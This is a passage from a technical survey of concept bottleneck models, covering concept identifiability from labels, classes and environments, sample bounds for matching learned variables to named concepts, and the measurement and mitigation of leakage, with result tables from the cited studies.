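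| Equal-probability loss | 1 | 4 | 99.5 | 5.4 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 4 | 99.3 | 4.9 |
| Diffusion model, longer training | 1 | 40 | 99.7 | 2.1 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7 | 10.2 |
| BEARS, stronger diversity penalty | 5 | 20 | 67.8 | 18.5 |

All the methods except the last stayed well calibrated on 0, with errors below 1%. The comparison favors averaging because it is given the correct symmetry group, while BEARS and the diffusion model use the rule only to compute label probabilities. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge this and say that their experiment measures the benefit of using known symmetries, not whether a method can discover them.

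Confusion sets also can't be equated with orbits when shortcuts merge concepts, because a relabeling that merges values isn't one-to-one and doesn't belong to any group. In MNIST-Half with a shared head, both shortcuts merge digits and the group contains only the identity, so averaging over it would leave a wrong head exactly as confident as before. Averaging over the larger group that permutes all digit pairs with the same sum would, for the pair (2,3), give some probability to (1,4), which no admissible map of a shared head produces.

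### Using the uncertainty to choose concept labels

None of these methods makes the concepts identifiable. On XOR, a well-calibrated head still gets half the digits wrong if it has to output a single value for each. But an annotator can use its probabilities to see where a label would help, and Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues report that BEARS makes it easier to collect informative concept labels. The probabilities of whole concept vectors are more useful for choosing labels than those of single concepts. If two bits each have probability 1/2, they could be independent and need two labels, or the head could put all its probability on (0,0) and (1,1), in which case a label on either bit determines both.

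## Identifying concepts from classes, environments and continuous representations

Digits, bits and yes-or-no concepts have finitely many values, so researchers can count the maps that fit the labels. A continuous concept, such as the width of the joint space in a knee x-ray, can be recoded in infinitely many ways, so researchers instead ask which kinds of change to the concepts would leave the data looking the same.

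Suppose a model has two outputs for two continuous concepts, joint space width $w$ and bone spur length $s$. The table lists three common answers.

| The data determine the concepts up to | The two outputs could be |
|---|---|
| Order, scale and shift | $10s + 1$ and $-w$ |
| Order and an invertible function of each concept | $s^3$ and $1/w$ |
| An invertible linear transformation | $w + s$ and $w - s$ |

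In the first two cases, each output still depends on only one concept, as in a model with the intended semantics, but in the third case neither output does.

Most of these results concern *generative models*, which must reproduce the distribution of the inputs, not only the labels. The results usually also assume that different concept vectors produce different inputs. A model that merges concept vectors cannot meet both requirements, so merging is impossible, as it is with a perfect decoder.

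### Comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use differences between classes. The learner sees images of sea animals, each with its class. Sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". A binary matrix $M$ records which classes affect which concepts, and given the class $c$, the concepts are independent:

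$$p(z \mid c) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid M_i \odot c),$$

where $M_i$ is the row for concept $i$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The learner knows neither $M$ nor the function that turns concepts into images. It looks for a model that reproduces the distribution of images in every class with as few links between classes and concepts as possible.

Sparsity helps because mixing concepts often adds links. If the "predator" output also depended on shells, it would vary with the turtle class as well as the shark class. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for any two classes, the outputs for concepts found only in the first do not depend on any concept of the second. Comparing sharks and turtles is therefore enough to isolate "shell". It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, but these two can still be mixed with each other.

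More classes can separate concepts that are mixed in one learned output. A shark and an octopus are both predators, but only the shark has a sleek body, so comparing them removes "predator" from the "sleek body" output. Comparing the shark with a sleek fish that eats plants would remove "sleek body" from the "predator" output. But if every class lives in the ocean, no comparison isolates "ocean". Under the theory, when the classes are diverse enough, all class-dependent concepts are identifiable up to their order and an invertible function of each. Identifying concepts that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, requires a further condition.

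Unlike an all-or-nothing result, the guarantee holds for some concepts even when the classes don't separate the others. But it doesn't carry over to the tasks with known label rules. There the concepts determine the label, so they are usually dependent once the label is known. If the car stops and there is no pedestrian, for example, the light must be red. These tasks violate the independence assumption, and their discrete concepts violate the requirement of smooth, positive densities. Bird species are closer to the intended setting, since a species largely determines which attributes its members have.

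### Several environments

Environments can play a similar role to classes. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), Rajendran and colleagues assume that concepts correspond to linear directions in an underlying space, and that an unknown nonlinear function maps points in this space to inputs. Each environment is a dataset filtered on certain concepts, such as x-rays selected for a narrow joint space. The learner knows which environment an input comes from but not which concepts that environment was filtered on.

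The proof compares the log densities of the environments to recover which concepts each one filters on, up to relabeling. This recovery relies on counting. For example, suppose one environment filters on one concept and another on two. The first environment's concept is among the second's if they filter on two concepts in total, but not if they filter on three. Every concept has to appear in at least one filter. A further step recovers the values that the environments select for.

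Someone may still have to recognize a concept with this method, even though nobody has to name it. If a radiologist picked out the x-rays with a narrow joint space, the resulting dataset amounts to a set of unnamed concept labels. The method saves annotation only when the environments arise in some other way, for example because different clinics see different patients.

### Classification alone

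A concept bottleneck model trained on labels alone is a classifier, so it matters whether classification can recover concepts without a generative model. Reizinger and colleagues studied this in 2024 for networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. According to Zheng and colleagues, this work and that of Rajendran and colleagues both show that the concept space can be identified up to a linear transformation if concepts are linearly represented.

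A guarantee of this kind covers the bottleneck layer as a whole but not its individual outputs. Suppose the true concepts are $z$ and the label scores are $Wz$. For any invertible matrix $A$, a head that outputs $Az$ and a rule with weights $WA^{-1}$ give the same scores:

$$(WA^{-1})(Az) = Wz.$$

The outputs named "joint space" and "bone spur" could therefore be $w + s$ and $w - s$ without changing any label. A factorized head would rule this out, and so would concept labels. For $k$ concepts, $k$ labeled examples with linearly independent outputs determine $A^{-1}$ if there is no noise.

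### Ambiguity as a set of transitions

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) puts many such results into one form. A model consists of a distribution over concepts and a mixing step that turns concepts into observed features. A *transition* is a transformation from one model's concepts to another's. It cannot be detected if both the distribution and the mixing step can be adjusted to compensate for it while staying within the model class. The remaining ambiguity is the intersection of the set of transitions that the allowed distributions permit and the set that the allowed mixing steps permit.

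For instance, suppose two independent concepts each have a standard normal distribution and are mixed linearly. A change to the mixing step can compensate for any invertible linear transformation of the concepts, but only rotations and reflections preserve their distribution. The data therefore determine the concepts only up to a rotation or reflection. That is not enough to give each output a meaning, since a 45-degree rotation makes each output an equal mix of both concepts.

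The discrete counts have the same structure when merging is impossible. The admissible maps are then those that preserve the labels and that the head can realize.

Noise can break this description. Squires and Ravikumar give an example with two equally common features, $u$ and $v$. In one model, two equally common concepts each produce a different feature. In the other, the first concept has probability 3/4 and produces $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise, while the second always produces $v$. Both models fit the data perfectly, but in the second model $v$ is equally likely to have come from either concept, so renaming the concepts cannot turn one model into the other. Their main theorems exclude such cases by requiring all the models considered to apply an invertible function followed by the same noise step. The discrete counts avoid the problem by assuming that the input reveals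 the concepts.

This framework has no labels or environments. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to inputs with an observed attribute, such as an environment or an experimental intervention. A transition must then work for every observed attribute at once, much as adding a second task leaves only the maps that fit both sets of labels.

Suppose the two normal concepts are independent in a second environment too, but the second concept's variance there is 4 instead of 1. Yi and colleagues compare environments through the difference in log density, which here is

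$$\log p(z \mid \text{second}) - \log p(z \mid \text{first}) = \tfrac{3}{8} z_2^2 - \log 2.$$

It depends on $z_2$ alone. After a rotation by 45 degrees, it would contain a product of the two new concepts, so they would be correlated in the second environment. If the model class requires independence in both environments, it excludes this rotation. Only the order and signs of the concepts remain undetermined.

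Trained networks don't always reach this level of separation. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. These autoencoders re-express a network's activations through a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. Most features tracked a single concept, but predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. By their measures, the autoencoders recovered the concepts up to a linear transformation but not up to order and sign. Linear probes trained on concept labels did better unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance.

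### Learning the concepts first and naming them later

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) combines the two approaches. An encoder first learns $d$ variables $M_1, \dots, M_d$ from data without concept labels. It uses *causal representation learning*, a family of methods that aim to recover the variables that generated the data, even when these influence one another. The method then uses a small number of concept labels to match the learned variables to named concepts.

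The theory assumes that the first step has succeeded up to order and an invertible function of each variable. Every named concept $C_i$ then depends on exactly one learned variable:

$$C_i = T_i(M_{\pi(i)}).$$

The labels only have to determine the matching $\pi$ and the functions $T_i$, whereas an ordinary concept bottleneck model has to learn from its labels how to recognize each concept in an image.

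To find the match for a concept, Fokkema and colleagues turn each learned variable into $p$ features (just the variable itself if $p = 1$, or several curves of it) and predict the concept's labeled values from the features of all $d$ variables. They fit the coefficients by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert C_i - \Phi\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda\sqrt{p}\,\sum_{j=1}^{d} \lVert \beta^j \rVert,$$

where $n$ is the number of labeled examples, $\Phi$ contains the features and $\beta^j$ the coefficients for variable $j$. This method is called the *group lasso*. Its penalty tends to set all the coefficients of an irrelevant variable to zero together. The variable with the largest remaining coefficients is the best candidate, and a final matching step ensures that no two concepts use the same variable.

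### How many labels the matching needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the labels, $E$ the largest acceptable error in any variable's coefficients, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure across all concepts. According to Fokkema and colleagues, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\left(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}$$

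labeled examples, each with values for all the concepts. To get the matching right, $E$ has to be less than half the size of the true coefficients.

The bound requires normally distributed noise, functions $T_i$ that the chosen features can express exactly, and weak correlation between the learned variables. With one feature per variable, every correlation must be at most $1/(14a)$ for some $a > 1$, and therefore below about 0.07. The constant is $c = 1 + 24/(7(a-1))$, which grows as the correlations approach that limit.

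Suppose there are ten concepts, one feature per variable, a 5% chance of failure, and noise a tenth as large as the true coefficient. If correlations can reach 1/28 ($a = 2$), the bound requires about 2,500 labeled examples. With 100 concepts, it requires about 3,500, because it grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts. If the variables are almost uncorrelated, $c$ is close to 1, and about 130 examples are enough for ten concepts.

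These numbers measure something different from the query bounds for discrete concepts, which count the error-free labels needed to rule out every remaining map. Here, the first step has already ruled out nearly all maps, and most of the labels are used to average out noise.

In experiments, far fewer labels were enough. On synthetic data with ten variables, even simple matching by correlation mismatched only 31% of the variables with five labeled examples, 4% with ten and none with 20. The group lasso also found the right matching in simulations with much stronger correlations than the theorem allows. For arbitrary smooth functions $T_i$, Fokkema and colleagues offer a more flexible version of the method, but prove only that it finds the right matching as the number of labels goes to infinity.

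### Comparison with concept bottleneck models

Fokkema and colleagues also compared the method with concept bottleneck models on a prediction task. They made each continuous concept binary by splitting its range at the midpoint, then computed a label from a random selection of the binary concepts. The table shows label accuracy for different numbers of labeled examples. Impurity measures how much information each predicted concept contains about other concepts, so lower is better. The "hard" bottleneck model passes definite concept values to its rule instead of probabilities.

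| Data and method | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Impurity at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: two-step method | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Synthetic: concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Synthetic: hard concept bottleneck | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Rendered images: two-step method | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Rendered images: concept bottleneck | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
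| Rendered images: hard concept bottleneck | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

With 100 labels, the two-step method was more than 20 points ahead of the bottleneck models on both datasets. With 10,000 labels, the bottleneck models overtook it on the synthetic data in both accuracy and purity, but the two-step method stayed ahead on the images throughout.

The comparison counts only concept labels and leaves out the data needed for the first step. For the synthetic data, Fokkema and colleagues generated a million samples, each with a record of the action that influenced the concepts, and used 80% of them for training. The image encoder learned from a sequence of 250,000 time steps in which the simulation randomly reset some variables, and its guarantee relies on knowing which ones. These resets are interventions, so for these images the phrase "without interventions" in the paper's subtitle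 is true only of the second step.

Labels in the second step can't fix a poor first step either, because a function of a single learned variable can't separate two concepts mixed in that variable. When Fokkema and colleagues replaced the synthetic-data encoder with an older one, impurity was still 0.26 with 10,000 labels.

Fokkema and colleagues also note that human concepts may not match the variables that generated the data. They add that the theorem doesn't cover discrete concepts, and that most current methods for the first step can't identify discrete variables that depend on one another. The discrete counts therefore remain the relevant theory for the digit, XOR and driving tasks.

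### Why a continuous concept still needs a scale and a threshold

Suppose joint space widths $w$ are evenly spread between 1 and 5 millimeters, and radiologists call a joint space narrow if $w$ is below 3 millimeters. An encoder has isolated width perfectly, but it outputs $m = 1/w$. The images alone can't determine whether the encoder should output $w$ or $1/w$.

A developer who sees only $m$ might split its range, 0.2 to 1, at the midpoint of 0.6, which corresponds to a joint space width of 1.67 millimeters. Every knee with a joint space between 1.67 and 3 millimeters, a third of the total, would then fall on the wrong side of that split. The developer also wouldn't know whether a large $m$ means a wide joint space or a narrow one.

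A few labels solve the threshold problem. If a radiologist labels the knees with the smallest and largest $m$ as narrow or not, the developer learns the direction. The radiologist can then label the median knee in the remaining range, and each label halves the share of knees whose status is unknown. After five of these labels, about 3% of knees remain unknown. If the radiologist instead labeled 20 randomly chosen knees, about 10% of knees would lie between the nearest labeled examples on either side of the threshold.

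Determining the scale requires different labels. If the developer knew that $m$ was a scaled and shifted version of the width, two exact measurements in millimeters would be enough. For an unknown curve such as $1/w$, the developer needs measurements across the whole range. Task labels can't replace these measurements. If the grade depends only on whether the width is below 3 millimeters, the developer can learn from the grades only which value of $m$ corresponds to 3 millimeters. A radiologist who corrected the output to "4", meaning 4 millimeters, would enter a value that the encoder never produces.

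## What identifiability does and does not guarantee about meaning

If the concepts are exactly identifiable, the assumptions about the data hold and training reaches a perfect fit, then the concept map $\alpha$ is the identity on the support. This means that on every combination of concepts in the training data, the output named "pedestrian" is "yes" exactly when there is a pedestrian. If the model also learns its label rule, the theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues guarantees this only up to a renaming.

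The support can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible concept combinations. In the bird dataset as Koh and colleagues prepared it, all photographs of a species have the same values for the 112 yes-or-no attributes, so the 200 species supply at most 200 of the $2^{112}$ possible combinations. For an unrestricted head, the guarantee covers only the combinations in the support. A factorized head is also right about new combinations of concept values if each part of the head is right about every value of its own concept. A learned label rule can still fail on these new combinations, as it did when Bortolotti and colleagues held back a quarter of the digit pairs.

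### Names come from outside the data

When the concepts are identifiable only up to renaming, somebody has to connect the outputs to words. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) tried to build this connection into a model that grades pain in sheep from photographs of the face. The model uses eight concepts from a clinical scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". A fixed, pretrained text encoder turns a phrase for each concept into a vector. The model compares each ear, eye and nose with the phrases for that part of the face, and a linear rule computes the pain level from the eight resulting scores alone.

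They trained the model with concept labels for each part of the face, and again without them.

| Training | Agreement on pain | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With concept labels | 0.524 | 0.801 |
| Without concept labels | 0.528 | 0.109 |

The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for a model that always predicts "no pain" and 1 for a perfect one. With only 484 images, 24 of them showing severe pain, the scores varied by about 0.1 between test folds, so the two models were equally good at grading pain. The fixed phrases evidently did not keep the names matched to the right outputs.

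The model's concept accuracy was 0.801, lower than the 0.869 it would have scored by always predicting the most common state of each part of the face. But that strategy would never find the rare states that indicate pain, whereas the model found 59% of the partly closed eyes and 53% of the rotated ears.

The score of 0.109 is also odd, because picking a state at random for each part would score about 0.40. The head may have learned the states under swapped names, for instance by outputting "partly closed" for open eyes. A few concept labels could correct that. Or its output may not have depended on the image, since always predicting the second most common state would score 0.113. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán scored the outputs without first looking for the best matching between outputs and states, so the result doesn't show whether the head had lost the information or only renamed it.

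Training with concept labels did not ensure that every output matched its name either. The most severe nose state, an extended V shape, occurs only once in the dataset. The model trained with concept labels predicted this state for six of the 11 noses in a sample of test images. All six were relaxed according to the annotators, and the model counted the supposed sign of severe pain as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. The output probably tracked some feature common in healthy sheep, which improved the pain prediction but made the explanation wrong.

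### Missing concepts and meaningless ones

Suppose the car with the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" must also stop for cyclists. When a cyclist is alone on the road, the model can predict the correct label only by reporting a pedestrian or a red light that is not there. The intended map is therefore no longer admissible, and more training data would only reinforce the error.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too.

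Developers can estimate how much the vocabulary leaves out. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is 1 if the input adds nothing about the label beyond what the concepts already provide. For incomplete vocabularies, they add a *side channel* of unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself. This closed the gap in label accuracy without making the named concepts worse. But the explanation then covers only part of each decision, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a channel as another place where unintended information can reach the label.

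High accuracy doesn't show that the concept vocabulary is meaningful. Many recent bottleneck models compute their concept scores by comparing an image's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers from a pretrained network, with one vector per concept. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear rule can separate the classes using the embedding, one can very probably still separate them using scores from random concept vectors, once the number of vectors is large enough in proportion to $d$. For example, $d$ random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the scores are an invertible transformation of the embedding and keep all its information. Assigning concept names to these scores at random would not affect the accuracy.

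### A nearly perfect fit

Theorems about perfect fits don't limit the concept errors of a model that is only 99.5% accurate. The two-concept car with a factorized head has concepts that are identifiable from the labels alone. But suppose 20% of the training scenes show a pedestrian, and only 0.5% show one without a red light. A head that reads the lights correctly and never reports a pedestrian gets 99.5% of the labels right, but it is wrong about pedestrians in 20% of the scenes. Only the rare scenes with a pedestrian and no red light rule out this map, and a finite training run may not fit them.

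*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can have similar output distributions but dissimilar internal representations, depending on how one measures each kind of similarity. It concludes that identifiability results may need further assumptions to be robust.

Some special cases have guarantees for imperfect fits, such as the bound by Wang and colleagues for shared heads trained on repeated inputs. For most tasks in this literature, only a test against concept labels can show how large the concept errors are.

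### Correct concepts from the wrong cue

The concept map records a head's output for each combination of true concepts, but not how the head computes it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A head that detects blue then outputs "wings" correctly on every training image. Its concept map is the identity on the support, so full concept labels would not reveal the problem. The head fails only when an image shows wings against a forest, or a blue wall without wings.

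The bird dataset makes such substitutions easy. Because all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, a head could recognize a species by its beak and predict the leg color labeled for that species, even if the legs are hidden.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for this problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the legs for "leg color", even when the head had trained on concept labels alone. The evidence is only suggestive, since Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods are poorly suited to these models.

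### Swapping concept heads

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose a different test. They train several models independently with the same vocabulary, then combine the concept head of one with the label rule of another. If "red" means the same thing in both models, the combination should work about as well as the originals.

The experiments tested this on bird photographs and synthetic images of colored shapes, with ten yes-or-no concepts and five classes. The experiments on synthetic images also varied $\lambda$, the weight of the concept loss. The table shows percentages for ordinary jointly trained models.

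| Task and concept weight | Label accuracy, own rule | Label accuracy, swapped rule | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, $\lambda = 1$ | 70.7 | 70.2 | 95.7 |
| Shapes, $\lambda = 1$ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Shapes, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| Shapes, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

With little weight on the concept labels, each model still classified nearly every image correctly, but swapping reduced accuracy to about chance for five classes. Concept accuracy was 51.6%, which is worse than predicting that all ten concepts are absent from every image. Each image has exactly four of the ten concepts (one shape, one color, one size and one position), so that prediction would score 60%.

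Swapped accuracy varied widely between pairs of models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to each model learning its own permutation of the concepts, so that a few pairs happen to match. To address this, they train one head with five label rules at once, each using a different random selection of the concepts. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, compared with 100% under stronger concept supervision.

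The test can't detect an error that all the models share. If every head predicts "wings" from a blue background, the heads are interchangeable but all wrong. The good result on birds therefore shows that the models use their concepts consistently, but it doesn't show that they predict "leg color" from the legs.

Concept heads can also disagree about single images even when average results are good. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, five interchangeable heads gave the concept "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

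### Leakage through soft scores

A concept can be correct and still carry information that its name doesn't cover. Most bottleneck models pass their label rule a *soft* score for each concept, such as a probability of 0.98, instead of a definite yes or no. *Leakage* occurs when these scores contain information about the label, or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept values contain.

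Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. Suppose the head outputs 0.99 for fur and 0.98 for tail when the image shows a cat, and the reverse when it shows a dog. Both scores round to the correct value, but the label rule can identify the animal by comparing them, even though the concepts themselves can't distinguish cats from dogs.

Joint training favors this small distortion. If cats and dogs are equally common, a rule that receives only the true concepts has a label loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The distortion adds only $-\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.98 \approx 0.03$ to the concept loss, and a rule with large enough weights can use it to bring the label loss close to zero. Joint training still favors a distortion at higher $\lambda$, because the head could make it smaller and the rule could amplify it more.

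*Hard* bottleneck models restrict the rule by computing a label for each definite combination of concepts and averaging the results, weighted by the head's probabilities. In the example, the probabilities that the two sets of scores give to any set of combinations differ by at most 0.01, so the predicted probability of "cat" can differ by at most one percentage point between the two animals. Havasi and colleagues also train the head and the rule separately in these models, so training does not push the head to encode the label.

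Leakage is easy to see when the bottleneck is too narrow for the task. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade knee x-rays using one concept each. A rule that received the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on which of ten concepts it used. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 for the same concepts. Since the true concept values could not support such accurate grades, the models' concept outputs must have contained other information.

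On birds, Havasi and colleagues measured how often a model gets all 112 concepts right at once.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint training, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

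If errors were independent, a head that got 94% of single concepts right would get all 112 right in only about one in a thousand images, so the 0.1% is less dramatic than it looks. However, the soft, jointly trained models predicted species less accurately when the experimenters replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, because this removed the leaked information. The model in the last row predicts each concept using the earlier ones, so it can learn that some attributes exclude others. Its label accuracy nearly matched that of the leaking models and improved when it received true concepts.

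### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor measure of leakage, since rounding discards the very differences that carry the hidden information. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare the predicted concept $\hat c_i$ with the true one $c_i$ by how much each reveals about the label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label. This *concepts-task leakage* lies between 0 and 1. In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" reveals nothing about the label and the soft score reveals it completely, so the leakage is 1 even though the rounded concept is always correct. A similar score, *interconcept leakage*, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

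Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that performed equally well on ordinary measures. On one set of synthetic images, both models in a pair predicted the concepts and labels perfectly, but when the experimenters supplied the true concepts as definite values, one model kept its accuracy and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

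They also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Removing some of the concepts from the vocabulary increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear rule for a task that needs a nonlinear one increased it in 7 of 9. Putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task leakage of 0.0017 for an energy-based model, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck model. The energy-based model scored lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A better check is to change a concept and see whether the prediction changes. An earlier version of the sheep model had convincing attention maps over the clinical phrases, but when Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed a phrase, the model's score for its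 predicted pain level changed by about 0.0001.

### Whether there is a bottleneck at all

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each output to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing in the objective prevents the output from carrying other information too. A single real number could in principle encode the whole image and still predict the concept perfectly.

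Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a penalty in the other direction, so that the concept must also predict the output. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the output toward 3 if the concept is present and toward $-3$ if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to each output, which masks small differences between images with the same concept value.

They tested this by withholding some concepts from the vocabulary and measuring the percentage of uncertainty about each withheld concept that the outputs still removed. The table compares ordinary models with minimal models that use the strongest penalty.

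| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, minimal | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the first two datasets, which contain simple rendered or staged objects, the label is an object's shape and the concepts are other properties, such as color and size, that carry little information about shape. The ordinary models still predicted shape almost perfectly, so most of their accuracy came from leaked information. They also predicted the concepts perfectly, so a user who checked only the two accuracies would have had no reason to doubt that the models predicted shape from the concepts.

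The remedy hardly worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal remains difficult for such varied images. Concept accuracy was only about 85%, so the outputs must often have missed their targets, and those errors can also carry information.

### What a negative result is good for

Counting concept maps can be useful even though real data rarely meet the conditions for a positive result. A negative result requires only one wrong map that the head can realize and that fits every label. A developer who finds such a map knows before training that even perfect label accuracy cannot show that the concepts are right.

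The maps that fit the task labels also show which concepts need labels. In the car example, a shared head classifies each detected object as a pedestrian, a red light or something else, and four maps fit the labels for stopping. All four classify trees, signs and parked cars the same way, so labeling those is unnecessary. They differ on pedestrians and red lights, and because the head can merge the two, the annotator has to label examples of both. For digit addition with a learned rule, annotators would only have to supply the digits' names.

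Counting maps can also miss problems. A head that predicts wings from a blue background has the correct concept map on the training data. So does a head whose rounded scores are correct but whose unrounded scores leak the label through small differences. Neither appears among the wrong maps, so the count does not indicate a need for labels to correct them. For correlated cues, the annotator has to choose examples that separate the cue from the concept, such as wings against a forest and blue backgrounds without wings. For leakage, extra concept labels are less useful than changing the model to limit the information the label rule can use.
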